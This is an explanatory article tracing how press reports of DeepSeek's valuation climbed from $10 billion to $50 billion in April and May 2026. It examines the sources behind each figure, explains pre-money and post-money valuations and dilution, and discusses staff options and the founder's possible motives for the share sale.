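# How DeepSeek's reported valuation rose from $10 billion to $50 billion in April and May 2026

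## DeepSeek, its founder and how a private company is valued

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money in computerised stock trading, founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In April 2026 DeepSeek was in talks to sell shares to outsiders for the first time. A company's valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price investors pay, or discuss paying, for a part of it. Over the next three weeks, the valuations reported in the press rose from "at least" $10 billion on 17 April to "up to" $50 billion by 8 May. All these figures came from unnamed people, and DeepSeek did not comment. The sale closed in June.

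### A company that lived on its founder's money

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which uses software to pick its trades, and it owned a great deal of computing power before most Chinese technology companies wanted any. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the Chinese journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) reported that the fund had grown to 100 billion yuan by 2021 and had spent about 1 billion yuan on a computer with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang told her that High-Flyer's own budget would pay for DeepSeek's research. He had also been talking to other possible funders, but with little success. He said that venture capital firms wanted products quickly and needed an exit, a chance to sell their shares at a profit, whereas he meant to put research first.

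DeepSeek later became famous for refusing investors, but venture firms seem to have turned it down before its success. Quartz's *DeepSeek's founder isn't interested in investors for now* reports these rejections in its summary of a Wall Street Journal report of March 2025. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said he had no financing plans in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said. He said the problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips.

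DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning models on several standard tests, at what looked like a fraction of the cost, and Nvidia's shares suffered their largest loss of value ever. According to the same Journal report, Tencent and Alibaba showed interest in working with DeepSeek, and the state-owned Bank of China offered a cheap loan. Liang held back because he feared that outsiders would gain influence over the company's decisions, according to the Journal's account as relayed in The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*. He was especially wary of government-linked money, because a tie to Beijing could make foreigners less willing to use his models. Even so, a national AI investment fund later backed the first round, according to Fortune (2026). When The Information broke the news of the talks in April 2026, it noted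 that DeepSeek had previously turned down several offers from leading Chinese venture firms and technology giants.

So Liang kept nearly all of DeepSeek. In May 2026 he controlled 89.5 per cent of it through personal holdings and affiliated groups, according to company filings cited in the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China's 'Big Fund' leads investment talks*. Because others held so few shares and none were for sale, DeepSeek had no market price.

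### Guesses at a price

At the end of January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an estimate that DeepSeek was worth $1 billion. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Propels Founder Toward Ranks of World's Richest* (2025) reported estimates from seven startup founders and AI experts. These ranged from about $1 billion to more than $150 billion, with the middle estimates between $2 billion and $30 billion.

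Much of that spread comes from the choice of comparable companies, which are similar businesses whose known valuations are used to estimate the value of a company without one. The Standard's *DeepSeek founders are worth US1 billion or US150 billion*, a full reprint of Bloomberg's article, lists valuations of $60 billion for Anthropic, $6 billion for the French company Mistral and $3 billion for Zhipu, a Chinese rival. Rudina Seseri, a venture investor in Boston, compared DeepSeek with Anthropic and OpenAI and estimated that it was worth at least $1 billion. Chanakya Ramdev, who runs a telecoms company in Ontario, compared it with OpenAI and estimated $150 billion, half of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation.

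However, OpenAI did not reach a $300 billion valuation until a funding round the following month. Xataka On's *DeepSeek's Founder Has Become One of the Richest People in Asia* puts its valuation from earlier rounds at around $157 billion, half of which is about $78 billion. The top of Bloomberg's range therefore came from multiplying one man's guess by a valuation OpenAI did not yet have. Jeffrey Emanuel, another of the seven, thought it "basically impossible to give a convincing answer" about a secretive firm that was funded by its founder's trading profits and whose revenue nobody outside knew.

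Compilers of rich lists still had to estimate DeepSeek's value, because Liang's fortune was mostly DeepSeek stock. TechNode (2025) reported that Hurun, which ranks China's wealthy, put his fortune at 33 billion yuan ($4.6 billion) in March 2025 and credited him with over 80 per cent of the company. Even if his whole fortune was DeepSeek stock, that implied a value of less than $6 billion for the company. About a week later, Forbes put his fortune at $1 billion, according to Ngo (2025) in *5 new tech billionaires emerge amid AI boom on Forbes 2025 list*. By November, although no outside investor had bought a share in the meantime, Forbes' *AI Wunderkind DeepSeek's Founder Debuts On China's 100 Richest List* put his fortune at $11.5 billion and DeepSeek's value at $15 billion.

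Forbes based its estimate on analysts and venture investors who said DeepSeek might be worth 5 to 10 per cent of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation. That gives $15 billion to $30 billion, and Forbes used the lower figure. But OpenAI's employees had by then reportedly sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and the same percentages of that give $25 billion to $50 billion. Alex Platt, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, preferred the $300 billion benchmark because DeepSeek had not yet launched a next-generation model and its sales were only a fraction of OpenAI's. His argument is reasonable, but it rests on judgement, and someone who rejected it could have reached $50 billion in November 2025 without any news from DeepSeek.

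Hurun avoided the difficulty in its next ranking of Chinese AI companies. According to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026), Hurun valued unlisted firms by comparable listed ones or by their latest financing. It left out DeepSeek, which it described as a company that focuses on fundamental research. Bloomberg waited for a real transaction before updating its billionaires index. On 13 July 2026, after the first round had closed, it raised its estimate of Liang's fortune from about $16.7 billion to about $36 billion, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng overtakes Amodei and Brockman as AI's richest founder* reported.

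### What a sale of shares fixes

In a funding round, a company usually creates new shares and sells them, so the money goes to the company rather than to its founder. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new investment, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the new cash.

Post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

New investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

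According to the first report, DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. Quartz, citing The Information, did not specify whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was post-money, investors putting in $300 million would get 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3.0 per cent, of the company. If it was pre-money, the company would be worth $10.3 billion after the investment, and they would get 300 ÷ 10,300, or 2.9 per cent.

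Suppose that DeepSeek had 100 million shares (an invented number). A pre-money valuation of $10 billion makes each share worth $100, so $300 million buys 3 million new ones, and the buyers hold 3 million out of 103 million. Liang still has the same number of shares, but they are now a smaller part of the total. This fall in existing owners' percentage stake is called dilution. If the $10 billion is a pre-money figure, his stake would drop from 89.5 per cent to 86.9 per cent, assuming that he bought none of the new shares himself. At a post-money valuation of $50 billion, the same $300 million would reduce his stake by only about half a percentage point. A founder who worries about control therefore has a reason to care about the valuation even if he has little use for the cash.

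For a sale this small, it hardly matters whether a valuation is labelled pre-money or post-money. The label matters more as the sale grows, and DeepSeek's grew a lot. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the company raised about 50 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of more than 350 billion. A week later Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, gave a pre-money valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan for the same round, which makes the post-money valuation about 417.5 billion. The two published figures differ by up to about 17.5 billion yuan, but the gap could be as large as 67.5 billion when both are post-money.

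Any valuation of this kind is also somewhat hypothetical, because nobody pays the full amount. In the opening example, an investor pays $300 million for about 3 per cent of the company, and the $10 billion figure comes from applying the same price to all the shares. That investor may be unusually keen, or may have won special terms, such as a right to be paid first if the company is sold, that make the stake worth more than the same number of ordinary shares. A funding round therefore does not establish what all the shares would fetch together.

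### Asking prices, offers and signed prices

A seller starts with an asking price, which it can name freely. An investor answers with an offer, often in a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions and usually leaves both sides free to walk away. For some weeks after that, the price may be only a figure under discussion, which both sides use but neither has accepted. A signed price is written into a contract that obliges the investors to pay and the company to issue the shares. Even then, the deal may have to meet conditions, such as official approval, before it closes and the investors pay.

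Reporters' wording usually shows how far a deal has progressed. The Financial Times wrote in May that a state fund was "in talks to lead" a financing that "could value" DeepSeek at about $45 billion, and that the list of investors was not final, so the figure was still under discussion. Caixin's figure in July was better supported because it came from a regulatory filing, in which Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, disclosed the terms of a subsidiary's indirect investment in DeepSeek.

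The first reported figure for DeepSeek, "at least $10 billion", was a minimum, and the last, "up to $50 billion", was a maximum, so comparing them gives the largest possible estimate of the rise. If the parties to a deal were considering anything between $10 billion and $20 billion, one newspaper could accurately print "at least $10 billion" on Monday and another "up to $20 billion" on Tuesday, and the valuation would appear to have doubled even though the talks had not changed. DeepSeek's reported valuation rose by far more than such a difference in wording could easily produce.

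### Why people talk

Share sales are confidential, so a published price means that somebody chose to disclose it. A high price helps the seller's side because later bidders start from it, and hesitant ones may take it as a sign that others are ahead of them. Middlemen who collect money from smaller investors in return for access to a deal also want investors to think there is a rush. Shareholders in a rival can gain too, because a high price for DeepSeek makes their own holding look cheap.

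A prospective investor may also publicize a low figure in the hope of holding the price down, and a seller may prefer low expectations that the final deal can beat. An investor who has dropped out, however, has a strong reason to say that the price had become absurdly high. Venture funds often like the press to report high valuations for companies they already own stakes in, because this makes their results look better. That motive was absent at DeepSeek, since no venture fund owned any of it before the first round.

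The people who spoke about DeepSeek did so anonymously, and their reasons are mostly unknown. The Financial Times identifies one of its sources as a person considering an investment. That person told the newspaper that DeepSeek's coding ability was among the best in China. A buyer trying to lower the price would not normally say this, but the person may simply have believed it. Having several sources is also less reassuring than it seems, because two people on the same side of a negotiation can share a figure and an interest in seeing it published.

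### Yuan and dollars

Caixin reported the size of the first round in both yuan and dollars, as 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Most English-language coverage of the talks gave only dollars, so the exchange rate is another small source of error. According to the Federal Reserve's *Chinese Yuan Renminbi to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate* (2026), a dollar bought an average of 6.97 yuan in January 2026, 6.84 in April and 6.80 in May. At those rates, $10 billion was about 68 billion yuan in April, and $50 billion was about 340 billion yuan in May.

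The yuan gained only about half a per cent against the dollar between the April and May averages, so currency movements explain almost none of the fivefold rise. They matter slightly more in comparisons with 2025 estimates. At the Federal Reserve's average rate for 2025, 7.19 yuan to the dollar, a company valued at 300 billion yuan would have been worth $41.7 billion, compared with $44.1 billion in May 2026.

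Rounding can distort a reported valuation more than the exchange rate does. A reporter who hears "300 billion yuan" in May and writes "about $45 billion" overstates the valuation by almost $900 million, roughly three times the amount DeepSeek was first said to be raising.

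## The reported figures, 17 April to 8 May 2026

Five news organisations produced nearly every figure in these three weeks: The Information (a subscription site that covers technology companies), Bloomberg, the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. Other outlets mostly repeated their figures, and some introduced errors.

### From $10 billion to $20 billion

The Information was the first to report the fundraising talks, on Friday 17 April. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026), a short summary published the same day, cites two people as saying that DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million from investors at a valuation of at least $10 billion. However, The Information's opening paragraph credits five people with the news of the talks, and CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly launches first funding round at over $10 billion valuation* (2026),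 published a day later, says four. Probably five people knew about the talks, only two of them supplied the figures, and CnTechPost's four is a mistake. If so, the $10 billion figure, from which every calculation of the rise begins, comes from only two people.

On Wednesday 22 April, The Information reported that the technology groups Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest in DeepSeek, which was now seeking a valuation of more than $20 billion. The Information had four sources for the talks but only one for the valuation. That person said DeepSeek had raised its target after its first discussions with investors drew immense interest. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report, in a summary that The Standard published as *Tencent Alibaba in talks to invest in DeepSeek*.

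The Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*, published on 23 April, also put the possible valuation at more than $20 billion, citing two people with knowledge of the discussions. They expected DeepSeek to raise only a nominal sum, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The newspaper credited The Information with breaking the news of the fundraising but attributed the valuation to its own sources, some of whom may also have spoken to The Information. Even so, this is the best-supported valuation from April.

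It was still far from a firm price. One of the newspaper's sources said that Liang was considering other ways to establish a valuation, such as buying back shares or using a method based on DeepSeek's performance, in case he and the investors could not agree on terms. So less than two weeks before the Financial Times reported a valuation of $45 billion, it was possible that DeepSeek would not sell any shares to outsiders.

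The two outlets also disagree about DeepSeek's valuation at the start of the talks. The Information reported $10 billion or more. On 6 May, the Financial Times wrote that the valuation had been $20 billion when the talks started "only weeks ago", and did not mention $10 billion.

The Wall Street Journal's April reporting suggests how both accounts could be accurate. According to a Chinese-language summary by HK01, a Hong Kong news site, DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million, and preliminary discussions had valued it at between $10 billion and $30 billion. If investors were discussing such different prices in the same week, The Information may have heard the bottom of the range first, and the Financial Times a figure nearer the middle. But The Information's source on 22 April described an increase in what DeepSeek itself was asking for, which a fixed range would not explain. Perhaps DeepSeek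 began with a wide range and dropped the lower end when it saw how many investors were interested.

### Bloomberg's $40 billion

On Thursday 23 April, Bloomberg cited one source as saying that Tencent had proposed buying up to 20 per cent of DeepSeek. The story also included a valuation of about $40 billion, but other outlets disagreed about which company it referred to.

The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic report *Tencent and Alibaba discuss investing in DeepSeek* appears to be a translation of the full story. In rough translation, it says that one can infer DeepSeek's valuation by comparing it with listed rivals such as MiniMax, at a valuation of about $40 billion. MiniMax is a Chinese model developer whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The $40 billion could grammatically be either company's valuation. HK01's Chinese summary makes the same comparison, with the same figure and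 the same ambiguity.

In her Reuters Breakingviews column *DeepSeek's $20 bln tag sends the wrong signal*, Robyn Mak took the $40 billion to be DeepSeek's valuation. She updated her first paragraph to say that the final figure might be closer to $40 billion, but the headline stayed at $20 billion. Claw Times, a small site that compiles other outlets' reports, took the $40 billion to be MiniMax's market value and gave DeepSeek's valuation as "over $20 billion".

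MiniMax's share price does not settle the matter. The Financial Times put the company's market value at $34 billion that day and Mak put it at $37 billion. A reporter might round either figure to "around $40 billion", though this is less plausible for $34 billion. But Bloomberg attributed the sentence to an anonymous person, and a reporter would not need an anonymous source for a listed company's market value, though the person may have been the source only for the comparison.

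This most likely means that someone in the talks thought DeepSeek should be worth about as much as MiniMax, or about $40 billion on either reading. That is weaker than an offer, and Bloomberg wrote that the parties had not settled on a valuation. It also repeated The Information's figure of $20 billion in the same story. According to the Journal's sources, several potential investors were instead comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot, a private Chinese company valued at $18 billion in its last funding round. An investor could therefore arrive at roughly $20 billion or roughly $40 billion in the same week, depending on which rival they used for comparison.

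### Two valuations on one day

The next increase came on Wednesday 6 May, when the Financial Times reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund was in talks to lead a financing that could value DeepSeek at about $45 billion. The fund, known as the Big Fund, is the state's main investor in semiconductors. Four people told the newspaper about the fund's role. The newspaper did not say how many of them had also given the valuation, or how much DeepSeek would raise.

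Reuters followed later the same day with a higher figure. In the version printed by The Standard, three sources said the sale could value DeepSeek at up to $50 billion, and "separate sources" said it could raise $3 billion to $4 billion. Business Day, a South African newspaper, ran the same report with the wording "as much as $50bn". Reuters acknowledged that the Financial Times had been first, but seems to have had at least some sources of its own. One source named a different lead investor, the 60-billion-yuan National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The Big Fund is that fund's main backer, so the two accounts are close, but a source merely repeating the Financial Times would have named the Big Fund itself.

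The Big Fund and Tencent both declined to comment to Reuters, which neither confirms nor contradicts the figures.

On Friday 8 May, The Information reported that DeepSeek now hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion), more than earlier reports had said, and that Liang planned to invest the most himself. It would be the biggest funding round by a Chinese AI company. The Information cited two people with "direct knowledge" of the talks. Reporters usually keep that phrase for people who took part in a negotiation or saw its documents, whereas someone "familiar with the matter" may have heard about it from a colleague.

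| Date | Outlet | Valuation | Sum to be raised | People cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | The Information, via Bloomberg Law | at least $10 billion | at least $300 million | two |
| 22 April | The Information | more than $20 billion | at least $300 million (target of 17 April) | one for the valuation |
| 23 April | Financial Times | more than $20 billion | low hundreds of millions of dollars | two |
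| 23 April | Bloomberg, via Al-Eqtisadiah | about $40 billion (DeepSeek or MiniMax) | none given | one |
| about 24 April | Wall Street Journal, via HK01 | $10 billion to $30 billion | at least $300 million | number not given |
| 6 May | Financial Times | about $45 billion | none given | four for the fund's role |
| 6 May | Reuters, via The Standard | up to $50 billion | $3 billion to $4 billion | three for the valuation |
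| 8 May | The Information | – | up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion) | two for the sum |

### What happened to the figures in retelling

Later accounts often gave a different timetable. On 19 May, Fortune wrote that reports of a $10 billion valuation emerged in mid-April and that the number hit $20 billion "within three weeks", but that rise took five days. Three weeks from mid-April is early May, when, by Fortune's own account, the valuation was already $45 billion to $50 billion. This timing makes the valuation seem to rise slowly for most of the period and then more than double almost overnight. Fortune also placed the $7.35 billion target before 6 May, two days too early.

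The same article opened by reporting that DeepSeek had "just" taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government, but the talks were still going on. As late as 4 June, Reuters' *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who described DeepSeek as preparing to raise the money. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* also presented talks as fact. The Financial Times had written only that the fund was seeking to lead.

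The Next Web reported in its headline that the price had more than doubled in two weeks, and in the line below that the deal had gone from $10 billion in mid-April to $45 billion. Both are defensible, because the headline fits the rise from $20 billion in late April and the line below it starts from the first report. But a reader might take "more than doubled" to describe the rise from $10 billion to $45 billion.

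Translation caused larger errors. Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million, called *yi*, so $20 billion is 200 *yi* dollars. The English headline of Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek's First Funding Round Sparks Frenzy Among Tech Giants* (2026) gives the valuation as "$200 Billion", ten times too high, although the summary beneath it has the right figure.

BestHub's *DeepSeek Raises Record ¥50 B in First Round* has the same problem and also mixes up currencies. It lists valuations rising from about 100 billion yuan in "early April" through 200 billion and 450 billion to 500 billion. These are the dollar figures in *yi* (100, 200, 450 and 500), mislabelled as billions of yuan. The correct starting figure was about 68 billion yuan, on 17 April. In the article's opening sentence, DeepSeek's valuation rises "five-fold in 21 days" to 350 billion yuan. That is 3.5 times the article's own starting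 figure but 5.1 times the correct one, so the "five-fold" claim is roughly right even though the listed valuations are wrong.

### Whether $45 billion and $50 billion were one price

The Financial Times and Reuters did not specify on 6 May whether their valuations included the money that investors would put in. If $45 billion was the pre-money valuation, adding the $3 billion to $4 billion that Reuters reported gives a post-money valuation of $48 billion to $49 billion, which could fairly be described as "up to $50 billion". The two outlets may then have been reporting the same price. This is an inference that no source in either story made.

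Converting the figures into yuan makes it more plausible, since "about $45 billion" could be a rounded version of 300 billion yuan. If investors then added the 50 billion yuan that The Information reported on 8 May, the post-money valuation would be 350 billion yuan. That matches the lower end of the range Reuters reported in June, when it specified that the round could value DeepSeek at 350 billion to 400 billion yuan ($52 billion to $59 billion) after the investment. A pre-money valuation of 300 billion yuan would account for three published figures.

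There are reasons for doubt, though. Round numbers can easily fit together by chance. Both outlets wrote of a fundraising that "could value" DeepSeek at a certain amount, which most naturally means its valuation after the deal, including the new money. Reuters also gave a maximum, so its sources may have mentioned several possible prices, including $45 billion. The investor list was not final, and two groups of people describing an unfinished negotiation could easily differ by $5 billion.

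Pre-money valuations are the better basis for measuring the rise, because post-money valuations include the money that investors add. If the Financial Times' figure was post-money and the sale was worth $4 billion, the pre-money valuation was $41 billion. If Reuters' maximum was pre-money, the valuation was $50 billion. The increase from $10 billion was therefore between 4.1-fold and fivefold, or 4.5-fold if both outlets were reporting the same price.

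### How much of DeepSeek was for sale

The amount to be raised grew much faster than the valuation. It rose from $300 million to $7.35 billion, a factor of 24.5, although this again compares a minimum with a maximum.

On the first report's terms, investors would have received about 3 per cent of the company for $300 million. After the valuation doubled, the same amount would have bought 1.5 per cent. Mak cited a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek was selling less than 3 per cent. A $300 million stake would be less than 3 per cent at any valuation above $10 billion, so that report doesn't help decide between the April figures.

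A 20 per cent stake would have cost Tencent $4 billion at a post-money valuation of $20 billion, and $8 billion at $40 billion. The Financial Times reported "low hundreds of millions" on the same day that Bloomberg reported the 20 per cent figure, and the two are hard to reconcile as descriptions of one deal. They are consistent if the Financial Times' sources were describing what DeepSeek wanted to sell and Bloomberg's source was describing what Tencent wanted to buy.

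By 6 May the sale had moved closer to what Tencent had in mind. At a post-money valuation of $50 billion, the $3 billion to $4 billion that Reuters reported would have bought 6 to 8 per cent of the company. The $7.35 billion reported on 8 May would have bought 14.7 per cent, or 12.8 per cent if the $50 billion was pre-money. Outside investors would have received less than these percentages, because Liang meant to buy the largest portion of the new shares himself.

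Selling 3 per cent of DeepSeek would raise $1.5 billion at a $50 billion valuation, compared with $300 million at $10 billion. The rest of the $7.35 billion comes from selling a stake about five times as large.

The reported valuation doubled in April, while DeepSeek, by every account, still wanted only a few hundred million dollars or somewhat more. Reports of a raise in the billions appeared in May, after the valuation had gone up. One potential investor told the Financial Times that Liang might consider raising more now that the valuation was so much higher. A sudden need for billions of dollars therefore doesn't explain the first part of the rise well, unless DeepSeek was hiding that need from the people it was negotiating with.

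### Testing "fivefold"

The fivefold rise comes from comparing The Information's minimum of $10 billion with Reuters' maximum of $50 billion. No single outlet reported an increase of that size from its own sources. The Information's minimum doubled in five days. The Financial Times' figure rose 2.25-fold in 13 days, from $20 billion to $45 billion. Reuters' own sources gave only one valuation in the period. A comparison of maximums alone gives an increase of only about two-thirds, from $30 billion, the top of the Journal's April range, to Reuters' $50 billion.

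These smaller multiples probably understate what happened, because each covers only part of the three weeks. The Information and the Financial Times both had "more than $20 billion" within about a day of each other, so it is reasonable to join their figures there. Doubling and then multiplying by 2.25 gives 4.5, the same answer as the pre-money calculation. (It has to be, since both run from $10 billion to $45 billion.)

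The first doubling is the least well-supported part of the rise. Two people gave the $10 billion figure, only one gave the higher target, and the Financial Times' account doesn't include the doubling. If the talks began at $20 billion, the total rise was between 2.25-fold and 2.5-fold, and the first report described a price that DeepSeek never seriously discussed with its main investors. However, the Journal's sources also said that discussions started as low as $10 billion, which is evidence against a $20 billion start.

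The April and May figures are also not directly comparable because The Information reported asking prices in April, while the Financial Times and Reuters reported something closer to a price under discussion in May. Buyers normally try to bring an asking price down, but the May price was more than twice the highest target The Information had reported in April.

Bloomberg's sentence leaves it unclear whether the $40 billion was DeepSeek's valuation or MiniMax's market value, and the timing of most of the increase depends on which it was. If it was DeepSeek's valuation, the figure rose by $30 billion within six days of the first report and by another $10 billion over the next 13 days. Investors would then have been discussing most of the increase before the public could try DeepSeek's V4 models, which were released on 24 April, according to Claw Times. If it was only MiniMax's market value,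 DeepSeek's valuation was still a little over $20 billion the day before the release, and well over half of the rise came afterwards.

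## What DeepSeek wanted: a price for staff options, then money for computing

When DeepSeek first approached investors in April, it seems to have wanted to establish a share price more than to raise cash. The two people who spoke to the Financial Times that month said the company had less free cash flow than its bigger competitors but no urgent or significant need for outside capital. They described the sale mainly as a way to reassure its researchers, who receive much of their pay in stock options. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price (the exercise price) and so gain the difference if the shares are worth more by then.

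Nobody could say what DeepSeek's options were worth, because no outsider had ever bought a share. One of the newspaper's sources said DeepSeek's cash pay was competitive, but the lack of a clear valuation put it at a disadvantage against Alibaba, Tencent and even other start-ups. Zhipu and MiniMax were listed in Hong Kong, so a researcher with an offer from either could look up its share price.

Three days after the first report, Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors*, gave an industry insider's account of the problem. The insider said that DeepSeek's staff had only the company's internal valuations, which would not impress top researchers until an outside institution had backed a price with money. The insider thought DeepSeek wanted to price the options and let staff turn them into cash, but was acting "too late".

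A sale of new shares sets a price for staff options but gives staff no cash, because the money goes to the company. The share buyback that Liang was considering as a fallback could have given them both, but buying back even 1 per cent of a $10 billion company costs $100 million, and DeepSeek would have set the price itself. His other fallback, a valuation based on DeepSeek's performance, would have cost nothing but been hard to make convincing, because the company had put so little effort into earning revenue. An outside investor's price is more believable because the investor loses money if it is too high.

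### How many people left

Luo Fuli, who had helped design DeepSeek's V2 model, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025. Guo Daya, a leading author of the R1 paper, went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Wang Bingxuan, a veteran of the team that trained DeepSeek's models, left for Tencent. Liu Xiaojie also reports that Ruan Chong moved to the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, and mentions a rumour that Wei Haoran, a main author of DeepSeek's text-recognition models, was about to join a large technology company.

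On 16 April, the day before the fundraising became news, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) relayed a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Guo's new pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. So this offer also consisted partly of options, but people could put a price on ByteDance's.

ByteDance was also worried about losing people. In late May it began giving staff in its AI division, Seed, options tied to that division alone, at $13 a unit, according to Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Staff could profit from Seed's growth without the rest of ByteDance diluting their gains.

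Estimates of DeepSeek's staff losses differ mainly in whom they count. A Chinese commentary translated in Crossing River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round* says at least five core research staff have left since the second half of 2025. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that 25 of the 391 people named as authors on DeepSeek's 27 technical papers had left, or 6.4 per cent. Of the 15 researchers who appeared most often on three of its main model papers, two had left. That is 13 per cent, about double the overall rate, but with only 15 people, one more departure would raise it to 20 per cent.

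These losses are small for a company whose rivals were reportedly offering at least double its pay. The Financial Times' sources also said that only a few researchers had left and that most of the staff were devoted to Liang's approach. This weakens any claim that a wave of resignations forced DeepSeek to sell shares. Liang could still have worried about further resignations, particularly because rivals had become much more valuable over the previous year and DeepSeek's options still had no price.

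### What a higher valuation does for an option

If a researcher had options to buy 0.01 per cent of DeepSeek, with an exercise price set when the company valued itself at $5 billion, buying the shares would cost $500,000. Both the percentage and the valuation are invented.

| Pre-money valuation | Value of the shares | Gain after paying the exercise price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million |
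| $20 billion | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| $50 billion | $5 million | $4.5 million |

When the valuation rises fivefold, the researcher's gain rises ninefold, because the exercise price stays the same. The option is worth somewhat more than the gain, since the shares could rise further before it expires.

The amount of money DeepSeek raises does not affect the value of the researcher's holding, which depends only on the price per share. New shares reduce the researcher's percentage, but the cash they bring in makes the company worth correspondingly more. A seller who mainly wants to keep staff therefore gains much more from a high price than from a large sale. The sale only has to be big enough to convince people that the buyer took the price seriously, and $300 million would do that.

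A higher valuation also lets DeepSeek match rivals' offers with a smaller share of the company. Giving one researcher shares worth $14.7 million, the annual figure reported for Guo, would take about 0.15 per cent of the company at a $10 billion valuation and 0.03 per cent at $50 billion.

A high valuation may appeal less to new recruits. If their exercise price is the current share price, they gain nothing until the shares rise further, and a $50 billion company has a harder time growing fivefold than a $10 billion one. A high price mostly benefits people who already hold options, which suits a company trying to keep its senior researchers.

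The need to value staff options explains why DeepSeek would welcome a higher price, but not why investors would pay it or why the sale later grew to billions of dollars.

### Whether DeepSeek opened low on purpose

A valuation of $10 billion was an odd place to start if a high price helps staff, since it was about a sixth of Zhipu's market value that month. Some Chinese commentators thought DeepSeek had chosen a low price to filter its investors.

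A lower price could have let DeepSeek choose its investors instead of having to take whoever would pay the most, because more investors would want shares than could have them. DeepSeek could then turn away those it disliked and impose hard conditions on the rest, and it did both. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu Jing, 2026), an account of the first round based on conversations with investors, describes a "whitelist" of acceptable funds. DeepSeek at first wanted each fund to invest at least 5 billion yuan, in yuan only, without passing parts of the deal on to others, and preferably without already owning shares in other developers of large models. Liang's most important condition was that investors should not poach his staff or encourage them to start their own companies.

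But these conditions would have filtered investors at almost any valuation, and most have nothing to do with price. A company using a low price as a filter would probably also hold it for a while, but DeepSeek's reported target doubled within five days. Researchers could also see from the published $10 billion valuation that their options were worth less than they might have hoped, which was the opposite of what DeepSeek wanted.

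It is more likely that DeepSeek set a cautious first price because it did not know what investors would pay and may have expected most of them to decline. Liang had long avoided investors, and Liu Jing reports that most of those who bought shares had not met him in person before mid-May. According to the Financial Times' sources, DeepSeek had no business model to show financial investors, and Liang was unwilling to share more than basic financial figures with technology companies. One source thought the most suitable buyers might be state-backed funds under no pressure to perform.

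### The war chest

From the start, The Information gave a different reason for the sale. Its 17 April report opens by describing DeepSeek as wanting to build up its "financial war chest" for the costly competition to develop leading models. Bloomberg Law's summary of the report lists more computing resources and higher pay for top talent as uses for the money. An AI entrepreneur quoted by Liu Xiaojie thought that Liang could not keep subsidising DeepSeek from his hedge fund forever.

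This seems to contradict the Financial Times, whose sources called the planned sum nominal. $300 million is small beside the billions that DeepSeek's rivals raise. But a person close to DeepSeek told Tech Buzz China that the company spends $300 million to $500 million a year, so the sum would have covered seven to twelve months of spending. DeepSeek could have wanted to set a share price and still have had plans for the money.

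At the same rate of spending, a round of $7.4 billion would last DeepSeek 15 to 25 years, so Tech Buzz China calls it a reserve rather than a budget. Either Liang had decided by then to spend much more, or he was raising money while it was available.

### Whether Mythos changed Liang's mind

On 26 June, after the first round had closed, The Information reported that Liang had decided to raise outside money because of Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. It cited three people familiar with his thinking. According to the summary of that report in The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026), Liang concluded that matching models of this class would take far more money for data and computing.

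Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a preview of Mythos on 7 April. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of companies and organisations that would use it for defence. For a Chinese laboratory, this meant that the American company was further ahead than its products on sale had suggested.

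Anthropic's announcement came ten days before the first report of DeepSeek's fundraising, so it could have prompted DeepSeek to raise money. Ten days is a short time, though, for DeepSeek to abandon a policy of several years and approach investors, and for five people to learn enough about the talks to tell a reporter. It is still possible, because Liu Jing also dates the formal start of the fundraising to April, and a founder who controls almost 90 per cent of his company can decide quickly. But a plan to price the staff's options could easily have been under way before the announcement.

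The size of the sale is harder to reconcile with The Information's account. The first reports put the target at $300 million, and on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, the Financial Times' sources still expected DeepSeek to raise only low hundreds of millions. If Mythos had convinced Liang that he needed vastly more computing power, we might expect him to have asked for billions immediately.

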